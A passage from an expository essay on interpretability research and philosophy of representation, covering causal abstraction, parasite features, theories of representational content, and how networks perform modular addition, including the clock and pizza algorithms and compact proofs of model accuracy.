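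Wu and colleagues object to the word "illusion" because they see such cases as facts about how networks spread information over many units. They apply the test to the third unit of the tiny network, which everyone agrees carries the signal, and the unit fails. Without its disconnected part, patching gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. This happens only if the remaining part of the direction keeps its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the definition of patching requires, brings the output back to 5. The same is true of the supposedly illusory direction, so the test doesn't distinguish the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the two directions exchange roles under a different choice of axes for the hidden layer.

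The GPT-2 result is harder to dismiss. Wu and colleagues note that the patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as a failure to find the clue. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components may share a signal, so a component that regularly supplies half the effect matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why a direction should have a larger effect than the block that contains it.

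*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives a general explanation for such excesses. It proves that the effects of perpendicular parts add up to approximately the effect of the whole. In the tiny network this holds exactly. Patching the third unit raises the output by 4, the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises it by 4, and the direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4, for a total of 4, the same as patching everything. So a part can exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way. A search that rewards larger effects will tend to find such parts. In one language model, a learned direction moved the verdict on film reviews three times as far as replacing the entire input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the search to match the effect of the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. So a stronger effect is not always better evidence, and patching the whole state is a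 useful check because it involves no search.

### Can every network match every algorithm?

*Causal abstraction* is the theory behind interchange interventions. In this theory, an algorithm is a correct higher-level description of a network if corresponding interventions on the two have corresponding effects. The algorithm's variables may not match single neurons, so researchers usually allow an *alignment map*, a reversible function that transforms the activations before the swap. Most use a rotation, which lets them swap values along directions in activation space.

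Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild conditions, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task if the map between them can be any reversible function. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, and every layer must have some activations that lead to each possible output. The network must also be large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order. Roughly, activations that differ for every input identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can work like a lookup table, sending each swap to activations that happen to give the required answer.

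Their experiments also used networks that could not do the task. On a version of the task with Mary and John, a flexible map reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even for language models with random weights. The map itself must have produced most of this match, much as a flexible probe can memorise labels. Accuracy was low on new sentences with names that had not appeared in training, so a match that holds on new kinds of input is much better evidence than one that holds only on familiar names.

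*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) compares the theorem to arguments by Putnam and John Searle that, if implementation is defined loosely enough, a physical system implements almost any computation. It also defends a more positive reading, that even a strange map describes interventions that control the network. However, *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not reveal where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is represented.

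Allowing only linear maps avoids the theorem, but an experiment can still suggest that a model relies on a feature it doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a language model that already makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects. The new neuron records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. They then consider a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb. Swapping the value along this halfway direction between "the man" and "the woman" can change "is" to "are", which would wrongly suggest that the model chooses singular or plural verbs by gender. They also report that distributed alignment search finds such parasite features in real models, in grammatical agreement and in two-digit addition.

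### Manipulating what one does not fully understand

Philosophers of science have also asked what successful manipulation shows. In 1983, Ian Hacking described an experiment in which physicists sprayed electrons and positrons onto a superconducting metal ball to change its charge. He concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real." His view, *entity realism*, is that we should believe in the things we can reliably use to produce effects elsewhere, even if our theories about them are false. An experimenter needs to know a few things electrons do to use them this way, but doesn't need a true theory of what they are.

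Othello-GPT fits this view well. Li and colleagues thought that the network encoded black and white non-linearly, while Nanda and colleagues found a linear code for "mine" and "yours". Both groups could edit the network's representation of the board, with an average of 0.12 and 0.10 errors respectively. Li and colleagues missed the simpler code, but their edits worked almost as well, and the conclusion that the network represents the board still held after the simpler code was found.

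Critics of entity realism object that an apparently successful manipulation can be spurious, and parasite features are a clear example. Features also differ from electrons in that nobody doubts a direction in activation space exists, since any list of coefficients defines one. Being able to manipulate the direction is therefore not a discovery. Researchers still need to show that the network uses it to represent the concept in normal operation.

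Hacking's demand for effects elsewhere suggests a test. A researcher can find a feature from one set of cases, then use it to predict the results of interventions that played no part in finding it. Li and colleagues trained their probes on ordinary games, yet their edits also worked on boards that cannot occur in any game. The alignment maps for random language models, however, failed when the names changed.

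## When does accurate tracking explain accurate output?

Interventions can show that a model relies on a feature, but the model's accuracy may still come from something else. In the rain box, the barometer moved the flag on a few days a year without making the forecasts any more accurate. To credit a feature with a model's accuracy, we need evidence that the output is right *because* the feature is right. One way to test this is to make the feature less accurate and measure the effect on the output.

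### Making a feature less accurate

In the rain forecaster example, it rains only when the pressure is falling and the humidity is high. Suppose the pressure feature is wrong on a random 10% of days, while the humidity feature is always correct. If the readout requires both features, its accuracy falls only from 100% to 95%, because half of the pressure feature's errors fall on days with low humidity, when this readout forecasts dry weather whatever the pressure. The table compares four readouts. A pressure feature that is wrong on a random half of days carries no information about the pressure.

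| Readout | Pressure feature always right | Wrong on 10% of days | Wrong on 50% of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires both features | 100% | 95% | 75% |
| Uses only pressure | 75% | 70% | 50% |
| Uses only humidity | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Reversed signs | 0% | 5% | 25% |

If e is the share of days on which the feature is wrong, the readout that requires both has an accuracy of 1 − e/2. Always forecasting dry weather would score 75%, so this readout can beat that baseline by up to 25 points, and the advantage shrinks to zero as the feature becomes uninformative. Better tracking therefore explains this readout's better forecasts. However, accurate tracking explains accurate output only if the readout uses the feature in the right way, because better tracking makes the reversed readout worse and makes no difference to the readout that uses only humidity.

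Whether tracking explains success also depends on the baseline. The readout that uses only pressure improves from 50% to 75% as the feature gets better, so tracking explains why it beats a coin toss. But the readout never beats the dry-weather baseline, so there is no success to explain relative to that baseline.

Which inputs the feature gets wrong also matters. Suppose half of all days are humid, and the pressure feature is right on those days and wrong on the rest. The readout that requires both features still forecasts perfectly, even though the pressure feature is right only half the time. If the feature is instead wrong on just 10% of days, but all of them are humid, forecast accuracy falls to 90%. A probe's overall score doesn't show whether the feature's errors affect the readout.

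An experimenter could run this test on a real network by patching, replacing the feature's value on a random 20% of inputs with its value on another randomly chosen input. In the rain forecaster, half of these replacements would be correct by chance, so the feature would be wrong on 10% of days. The experimenter could then gradually increase the share of replacements to see whether the network's accuracy falls as tracking gets worse. But this wouldn't show which concept matters, because random replacements weaken the feature's correlation with everything it tracks.

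### Which correlation explains the success?

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, proposes a way to choose among the many things that an internal component correlates with. His account starts from a system's *task functions*, which are outcomes that the system produces reliably in a range of circumstances and that evolution, learning or their contribution to the system's survival has stabilised. A component represents a condition if its correlation with that condition plays an *unmediated* role in explaining how the system performs its task functions. The role is mediated if the explanation also depends on a correlation between that condition and something else.

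One of Shea's examples is a toy robot that moves along a workbench until it reaches a power source. One component, r, correlates with the robot's position, and another, t, with the position of the power source. A third component computes t − r, and a fourth uses this difference to set the robot's velocity. If the robot is 30 centimetres along the bench and the power source is at 80, the difference is 50 and the robot drives forward.

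Now suppose the bench is lit from one side, so the light gets dimmer along it. Component r then also correlates with the brightness where the robot is, and t with the brightness at the power source. But comparing two levels of brightness helps the robot reach the power source only because brightness varies with position. An explanation in terms of brightness needs this extra fact, while one in terms of position doesn't. So according to Shea's condition, r represents position.

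Shea also suggests asking how much performance would improve if a particular correlation were stronger. Suppose that when r has a certain value, the robot is at a certain place 95% of the time. Raising this to 100% would make the robot reach the power source more reliably. Strengthening the correlation between r and the signals from the robot's sensors would help less, because the sensors are an imperfect guide to position. The noisy rain forecaster example uses the same idea, but weakens a correlation instead.

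Shea treats the test only as evidence, because it can mislead. A backup mechanism may maintain performance when a correlation weakens, much as other components of a language model can take over from one that a researcher has ablated. The test can also fail to distinguish between two concepts. Shea's example is ALCOVE, a neural network that sorts objects into two categories. Each unit in its middle layer responds to one particular object, and the output units respond to the categories. Mistaking one object for another in the same category causes no sorting error, so a stronger correlation with the object would improve sorting exactly as much as a stronger correlation with its category. Shea concludes that the middle units represent objects, because otherwise the explanation would omit that the network first identifies the object and then uses that to find the category.

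Even in the robot, what component t represents is partly indeterminate. Component t correlates equally well with "the location of a power source" and "the location of something worth reaching", which are always the same for this robot. Shea accepts that there is no fact about which of them t represents.

To apply the condition to a language model, we also have to decide what its task is. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków but most people haven't heard. A model that still gives "Warsaw" as the capital is wrong if its task is to answer factual questions, but right if its task is to predict what people write. A feature that tracks how people use city names could still explain success at predicting text, but no longer success at answering factual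 questions.

Williams, following Shea, uses training to determine what the task is. Early training rewards a language model for predicting the next token, while later training often rewards it for answers that people prefer. But *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* questions whether training is the kind of learning that can give internal states a representational function. It also notes that most networks learn from texts and photographs that people made, so their features may represent only how people represent the world.

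### Correcting a feature

Harding adapts these ideas to experiments on language models. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it meets three criteria:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the model uses this information to perform its task.
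- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

A successful probe is evidence that a model contains information about a property. To test whether the model uses that information, the experimenter reduces it, leaves information about other properties unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse in the way one would expect from that loss. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. Removing the information that the subject is singular should move both probabilities towards 50%. If the model instead switches to "was" at 99% and "were" at 1%, its output has changed, but it still has the information that the subject is singular.

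By this standard, the reversed rain forecaster doesn't use its pressure feature to perform its task. Changing the feature does change the forecast, but adding errors to the feature improves the forecasts.

The test for misrepresentation uses inputs that the model gets wrong. Harding imagines that the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher suspects it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activations so that they represent "waltzes" as a noun, again leaving other information unchanged. If the explanation is right, BERT should now assign a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

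Correcting a feature this way gives better evidence about why a model is accurate than removing the feature does, because it tests whether making the feature right makes the output right. If the rain forecaster is 95% accurate because of a noisy pressure feature, correcting the feature on the days it is wrong raises accuracy to 100%. In the reversed forecaster, the same correction lowers accuracy from 5% to 0%.

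Both tests are hard to carry out perfectly. The same activations can carry information about many properties, and no researcher can train a probe for all of them. Harding suggests checking a wide selection of properties and comparing the side effects with those of random changes of the same size.

Others doubt that a definition of representation needs the third criterion. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which requires representations of truth to be accurate and to affect the model's output, finds the criterion redundant for its purposes. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects to the idea behind it, that correct representation explains success and incorrect representation explains failure. In Yetman's example, someone who reads a map of Toronto with the compass the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but they are still using a map of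 Toronto. Yetman adds that a map that is wrong about everything except the highways works as well as a perfect map for a driver who uses only highways.

In the rain forecaster, the reversed readout is like the traveller with the compass the wrong way round, and the pressure feature that is right only on humid days is like the map of the highways. Yetman is right that representation by itself explains neither success nor failure. But for a particular readout and input, whether the feature is right can still determine whether the output is right, and correcting the feature tests this.

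### Defining content by success

*Success semantics* connects content and success much more tightly. *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions* reports that J. T. Whyte proposed in 1990 that a belief's truth condition is whatever would be enough for the actions it causes to fulfil the desires behind them. Suppose someone wants to stay dry without carrying an umbrella, and a belief leads her to leave it at home. Leaving it there will fulfil her desire if it doesn't rain, so the belief is that it won't rain.

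A forecasting model has no desires, but we can apply success semantics to it by using the desires of the people who rely on it. Suppose the model has a single feature that is active exactly when rain is coming, and a readout that turns this activation into a forecast of dry weather. People who act on this forecast get what they want only if the weather stays dry, so success semantics implies that the feature means "it will stay dry" and is wrong every time. An account based on correlation implies that the feature means "rain is coming" and is right every time, so the error must be in the readout. The two accounts differ only in whether they place the error in the feature or the readout, since the activations and forecasts are the same under both.

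The more serious difficulty is that success semantics seems to explain things in the wrong order. Wrenn notes in *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth* that it explains a belief's truth by the success of actions, rather than explaining success by truth. If a feature stands for whatever would make the output succeed, saying that the output succeeded because the feature was correct explains little. Shea's account does better because it starts from a causal explanation of how the system performs its task, and that explanation can turn out to be false.

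### Is the causal story complete without content?

Anyone who knows a network's weights can calculate its output for any input without mentioning the weather, grammar or chess. What, then, do we add by saying that a feature stands for falling air pressure?

Shea agrees that describing a mechanism in terms of representation sometimes adds nothing. When someone pulls a rifle's trigger, the firing pin shoots forward, the charge ignites and the bullet flies out. We could say that the firing pin represents the movement of the finger and instructs the charge to ignite, but that would only relabel the steps of an explanation we already had.

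Citing what an internal state represents explains more when many different inputs and movements belong to the same pattern. Shea's example is a monkey that has learned to choose the larger of two collections of objects. Its brain states correlate with the number of objects across many arrangements, and it reaches for the larger collection with different arm movements on different occasions. If we describe only the light entering its eyes and its muscle movements, we get a long list of cases with nothing obvious in common. Shea compares this to watching a teenager play a smartphone game without seeing the screen, so that the thumb movements seem arbitrary.

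A network's internal computation alone can't explain its accuracy, because accuracy is a relation between the output and the world. The forecaster's arithmetic explains why it predicted rain. But in a town where it rains when the pressure is falling and the humidity is low instead of high, the same arithmetic would give the right forecast only half the time. Any explanation of the forecaster's accuracy must therefore include facts about the weather.

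A critic could accept this and still object to the word "representation", because we can describe the correlations, the readout and the weather without saying that anything stands for anything else. Shea replies that an explanation using only these separate ingredients is more complicated and misses the fact that they regularly occur together in nature, which lets us predict some from others. He adds that if the critic accepts that the ingredients form a real and useful group, the dispute is only about the label.

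The first reply is strong for a general science of brains, but weaker for a single network. To explain why the rain forecaster is 95% accurate, we only need to say how often its pressure feature matches the pressure, on which days, and how the readout uses the feature. Calling the feature a representation may help us compare the forecaster with other systems, but it doesn't explain any more of the forecaster's accuracy.

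Talk of representation can also be useful in research without picking out any special relation. In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond argues that it helps scientists use the structure of one domain as a model of another. For example, researchers understand a pin-and-slot device in the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical calculator, by describing it in terms of the Moon's irregular motion. They can then work out which parts of the mechanism should correspond to which parts of the astronomy. On this view, calling a direction in activation space a "pressure feature" helps researchers guess how later layers use it, and they can test the guess whether or not the direction refers to pressure.

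### Do "true" and "refers" explain anything?

*Deflationists* about truth have a more general reason to doubt that reference explains success. They hold that truth doesn't cause anything, and that "true" is mainly a device for repeating and generalising claims. In Wrenn's example, Jack finds Jill because he has a true belief that she went up the hill. A deflationist would say instead that Jack found Jill because she went up the hill and he believed that she did. This seems to explain the same thing without mentioning truth.

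Horwich (1998), in *Truth*, argues that even in the laws of cognitive science, truth serves only to let us generalize. Wrenn discusses Horwich's example of Bill, who gets a beer by nodding to the bartender because he wants a beer and truly believes that nodding will get him one. We can replace "his belief is true" with "nodding will get him a beer", and the explanation works just as well. Gamester (2017) describes how deflationists extend this to the general claim that true beliefs lead to success, where they say truth only lets us cover many individual explanations at once.

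We can treat features in the same way. On Monday the forecaster correctly predicted rain because its pressure and humidity features were both on, and the pressure was in fact falling and the humidity high. On Tuesday its pressure feature was off, the pressure was steady, and it correctly predicted dry weather. We can explain both predictions without saying that the features refer to anything. To cover the whole year, we could say that the features correctly represented the weather, but this might only be a shorter way of giving 365 daily explanations.

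Philip Kitcher objected in 2002 that this leaves out *systematic* success, such as a person's ability to keep finding her way around a town. According to *Kitcher, Truth and Practical Success*, he noted that her actions both follow from her beliefs and desires and are effective means to her ends. He asked why the same actions do both, and answered that her beliefs correspond to the facts. The article replies that this explanation needs a notion of practical competence, which brings back the original difficulty. Lee (2013), in *Kitcher's Explanatory Demand and the Appropriate-Means Requirement on Successful Action*, treats Kitcher's demand for an explanation as the most important challenge to deflationism.

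In 1995, Stephen Leeds suggested how deflationists could explain success that depends on background beliefs. A person holds the beliefs she acts on because of her background beliefs, and the beliefs she acts on are true because the background beliefs are true. Her reasoning therefore follows the same order as the facts that explain one another. For example, a traveller may conclude that the station is to the north because she believes that it is by the river and that the river is to the north. Those two facts also explain why the station is to the north.

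Wrenn thinks this still explains successes one at a time. Explaining why each male in a population is male and each female is female doesn't explain the ratio of males to females. Similarly, explaining why each of last year's forecasts was right doesn't explain why tomorrow's will probably be right.

But Wrenn argues that Kitcher's *causal correspondence* theory does no better, because it makes what a belief refers to depend on the causal history that produced it, while the success of an action depends on what the belief does now. The same applies to the tissue classifier, which would be just as accurate if the same weights had come from a random number generator. On a theory that makes reference depend on training history, the features of this untrained copy might refer to nothing, even though the copy is exactly as accurate as the original. If so, a difference in reference can't explain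 a difference in accuracy.

This argument limits what Shea's account can explain here, but it doesn't refute that account, which Wrenn doesn't target. Shea's task functions depend partly on history because he also wants to explain how evolution or learning stabilised a system's behaviour. That history can help explain how a network came to have its weights, but not why a network with those weights is accurate.

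Even so, Kitcher was right to ask for an explanation of the pattern, and we can give one for the rain forecaster. Its readout requires both features, just as rain requires both conditions, so we can expect correct forecasts on untested days as long as the features keep tracking the conditions and the weather keeps working the same way. This explanation is close to Leeds's idea that a person's reasons follow the order of the facts, and it needs no further relation of reference.

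### Relations among features

Structural accounts of representation center on this match between relations. A *structural correspondence* pairs internal states with things in the world so that relations among the states preserve relations among the things. On a map, for example, if one dot lies between two others, the town it stands for lies between the other two towns. Artiga (2024) explains that philosophers use cases of structural correspondence to defend explanations that appeal to representation, because the processes involved are hard to explain otherwise.

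Language models contain many such correspondences. Williams describes a study by Abdou and colleagues in which the activations for colour words such as "violet" and "turquoise" were arranged somewhat like the colours themselves, with similar colours closer together. Gurnee and Tegmark found directions along which events were ordered by date.

A correspondence by itself explains nothing, because almost any set of states will correspond to something. According to Williams, the model must also exploit the correspondence, which requires two things. First, later processing must be *causally sensitive* to the relation among the internal states. If neurons differed slightly in hue, their colours might happen to match some pattern in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's colour. Second, the correspondence must be *relevant to success*. Distances between activity patterns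 in a frog's brain might by chance match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain used those distances, their match with the asteroids wouldn't explain how the frog catches flies.

The best-known possible example in an animal is the map of places in a rat's brain. Each place cell is most active when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another. In several models of route planning, the brain can find the shortest way to a goal by following these connections while the rat stays still. If these models are right, the rat succeeds partly because the connections between its place cells match the connections between places.

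Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found some evidence of causal sensitivity in language models. They prompted models with the fact that the capital of France is Paris, followed by a question about the capital of Poland. In certain layers, the model added a vector to its activations that changed its likely answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector on other prompts could change "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". It often made the right capital more likely without changing the answer, and in 37% of cases it had no effect. Williams speculates that the model may calculate the difference between its activations for France and Paris and then apply it to Poland, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

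Whether a network can use a relation depends partly on its architecture. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different tokens, make relations between activations available to later computation. They multiply pairs of activation patterns to produce a number that measures how the two are related. Recurrent networks, an older design, compress what they have read into a single state and have no comparable operation. Two networks could therefore have equally good arrangements of colours or dates, but only one of them might be able to use the distances between them.

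Researchers could adapt the noise test to relations by gradually distorting the distances among a model's colour states and checking whether its answers about colours get worse in proportion. A decline would show that the model's success depends on how those states are arranged. But Williams points out that the ways people use colour words also mirror the similarities among colours, so the test wouldn't show whether the arrangement helps because it matches the colours or because it matches how people write about them.

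## What does a complete explanation of success look like?

For most tasks, nobody can say exactly what the right answer depends on, so it is hard to tell whether an explanation of a model's accuracy is complete. Modular addition is an exception. It is like ordinary addition, except that the count returns to zero when it reaches a fixed number, the modulus. For example, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. Arithmetic determines every answer, the number of possible questions is finite, and networks that learn the task can be small enough for researchers to study every part.

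### Adding on a circle

On a clock face, each number n sits at 30n degrees. To add 9 and 5, we add their angles, 270° and 150°. The total is 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, the position of 2.

A network can do the same with cosines and sines. For a modulus P, it represents a number a by the two features cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/P. The whole number k is the *frequency*, which says how many times the numbers from 0 to P − 1 wind around the circle. The network then combines the features of a and b:

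cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, the readout gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so the readout can store them as weights. The score is 1 if c is the right answer and lower otherwise. The table gives the scores for 9 + 5 modulo 12 at two frequencies.

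| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 7 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.13 higher than its neighbour 3, so a little noise could reverse their order. Frequency 5 puts neighbouring numbers 150° apart, so 3 gets a low score there, and adding the two scores brings its total to 0. The closest competitors are then 4 and 0, each with a total of 1, and the right answer leads by 1 instead of 0.13.

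### The algorithm in a trained network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this algorithm in a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it reached nearly 100% accuracy on the rest. It used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The readout depended almost entirely on ten directions, one cosine and one sine for each of five frequencies. Along each direction, a single wave in a + b accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in the activations. The sum of five cosines that the algorithm predicts accounted for 95% of the variation in the final scores. When the researchers removed any of the five frequencies from the scores, the predictions became clearly worse, but removing everything else improved them. The features for the input numbers also contained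 a sixth frequency, which later parts of the network used little. A probe could have found this frequency too, although it does not explain the network's accuracy.

The network's training history shows that the circles were not enough. It first memorised the training pairs and did badly on new ones. Its accuracy on new pairs jumped only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed jump that researchers call *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues found that the network developed the circular algorithm between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while its performance on new pairs hardly changed. Accuracy jumped only afterwards, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. So to explain why the trained network succeeds, we also have to say that nothing else in it now overrides the algorithm's output.

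### Same circles, different algorithms

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, which lets a transformer vary how much weight it gives each token, and others gave every token equal weight. Networks of both kinds could place the numbers on circles and answer every question correctly, but they seemed to use the circles differently.

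The networks with ordinary attention seemed to add angles as described above, which the researchers called the *clock* algorithm. It requires multiplying the features of one number by those of the other. The networks with fixed attention seemed to use a *pizza* algorithm, which averages the two points instead:

1. Find the point halfway between a and b. On a clock face, the midpoint of 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, halfway between the centre and the rim.
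2. Find the line through the centre on which this point lies. All pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints on the line through 1 and 7.
3. Double the angle. The direction of 7 is 210°, which doubles to 420°, the position of 2. The direction of 1 also doubles to the position of 2.

The resulting score has an extra factor:

pizza score = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

For 9 + 5 with frequency 1, this factor is 0.5, which halves the right answer's lead. For 10 + 4 it is zero, because 10 and 4 are on opposite sides of the clock and their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is also the centre, but 9 + 3 is 0 modulo 12 and 10 + 4 is 2, so a midpoint at the centre does not determine the sum.

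When the modulus is 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but some pairs are close enough to cause errors. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, whereas a clock network with three circles scored 100%. The extra circles help because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't on another.

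A researcher who found the circles and showed by an intervention that the network relied on them would therefore still not know which algorithm made the network accurate. The circles also don't guarantee accuracy. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a two-layer network of cosine features almost certainly gives the right answer if it has enough neurons and its output weights match its features. Each neuron responds to two waves, one in a and one in b, and its output weights match if they form a wave whose shift is the sum of those two shifts. Moving every output wave one step further around its circle would leave the features unchanged but make every answer too large by one.

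Other features would also work. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that networks built from square waves, which jump between two values instead of curving, also reach perfect accuracy as they get wider. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls circles a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. But among the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy, only 34% had clean circles by their strict measure.

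### Are they really two algorithms?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that all these networks follow the same, more general strategy, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, a number's remainders on division by 3 and by 4 determine its remainder on division by 12. For example, if a number leaves 2 when divided by 3, its remainder on division by 12 must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. If it also leaves 2 when divided by 4, that remainder must be 2, 6 or 10, so it is 2.

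A prime modulus such as 59 cannot be split up like this, but a neuron can still respond to a set of numbers that are close together on one of the circles. On the 12-hour clock face, the numbers closest to 2 are 1 and 3 at frequency 1, and 7 and 9 at frequency 5. The only answer in both {1, 2, 3} and {7, 2, 9} is 2.

This account also explains why networks need so few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues prove that if a network adds up cosines with m randomly chosen frequencies, the right answer beats every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, provided that

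m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With a modulus of 113, six frequencies are enough to give the right answer a 90% chance of leading by more than a tenth of the highest possible score. With a modulus a hundred times larger, nine are enough. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared the two designs more directly in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They studied the input to the first layer of neurons in hundreds of networks and found almost the same pattern with ordinary attention as with fixed attention. In a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the clock, more than 99% of the variation in a group of neurons lay in two dimensions and formed the disc of midpoints that the pizza algorithm uses. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues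 conclude that the clock, as originally described, does not arise in practice.

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, however, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found that the clock formula accounted for 98% of the variation in a pizza-type network's output scores, compared with 86% for the pizza formula. The clock formula fits better because most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency. Doubling the frequency brings nearly opposite numbers close together, so this second response helps most on the pairs that the pizza algorithm handles worst. These networks seem to start with midpoints, as the pizza algorithm does, and end with scores close to those of the clock algorithm.

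Whether we count one algorithm or two depends partly on how much detail we want. McCracken and colleagues compare the situation to a standard method for searching a graph, which programmers can implement with different data structures. The general account explains why such different networks all succeed, but we need to know about the midpoints to predict that a pizza network reduced to one circle will fail on nearly opposite numbers.

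### How much accuracy can an explanation guarantee?

We could compare explanations by how much of a model's accuracy we could prove from each one. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 151 small transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers averaged 99.92% accuracy. They attend more to larger numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, and then copy the number that gets the most attention.

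A computer can prove how accurate such a network is without an explanation, by trying all 16.8 million inputs. But a good explanation should allow a shorter proof, because it lets us treat many inputs as one case. In that proof, we have to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. If it leaves out a small part of the network, for example, we have to assume that part pushes the output towards a wrong answer on every input.

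| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation: tries every input | about 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| The division into separate paths, checking each exhaustively | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| The full explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but ignoring that some parts hardly vary | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The proofs that use more of the explanation are much shorter, but they guarantee less. The last two rows are the most informative because their proofs are about equally long, yet using one more fact about the network doubles the guarantee. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of the same kind, networks that fitted the explanation more closely tended to have higher guarantees.

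A low guarantee does not always mean that the explanation is wrong. The networks contain many small irregularities that cancel out in practice, but anyone writing a proof has to assume that they add up unless they can show why they don't. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why the irregularities cancel. In that case, even someone who fully understood the network could not write a short proof of its full accuracy. The score is therefore better for comparing two explanations of the same network than for deciding whether an explanation is complete.

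Applied to modular addition, the method exposed a gap. Earlier researchers had described what goes into the neurons of a pizza network and what comes out, but they had only checked by trying every input that the neurons double the angle. Yip and colleagues explained how they do it. Each neuron has its own shift φ, and its contribution is like the area of a thin rectangle under a curve. Adding up the neurons approximates the integral

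∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a+b−c))

where φ runs from −π to π. In a trained network, the sum differed from the integral by only 3% to 5%. The proof could guarantee only that the error was below 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. That is better than the 100% they counted as uninformative, but the distance from the true error shows that part of the mechanism is still unexplained. Yip and colleagues say that they do not fully understand how the network spaces its rectangles so that the errors cancel.

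In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) extended compact proofs to a wider family of operations that includes modular addition. They showed that a more detailed explanation gives a higher guarantee for a proof of the same length, according to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026).

*Interactions between crosscoder features* also tests how much features explain by themselves. A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder that describes several layers of a model with one set of features. In principle, this description can be turned into a proof automatically. But for a small language model that writes children's stories, the features gave no useful guarantee for the whole model, because they leave out how features interact inside neurons. Keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron of one layer retained 10% of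 the performance that the full set of features preserved. Training the crosscoder to avoid interactions raised this to 63%. A list of features can therefore reconstruct the activations fairly well and still omit most of what the model's next step does with them.

Another approach is to search for circuits that come with a formal guarantee from the start. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this using existing neural network verification software, which cannot yet handle the largest models.

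### Matching the steps as well as the answers

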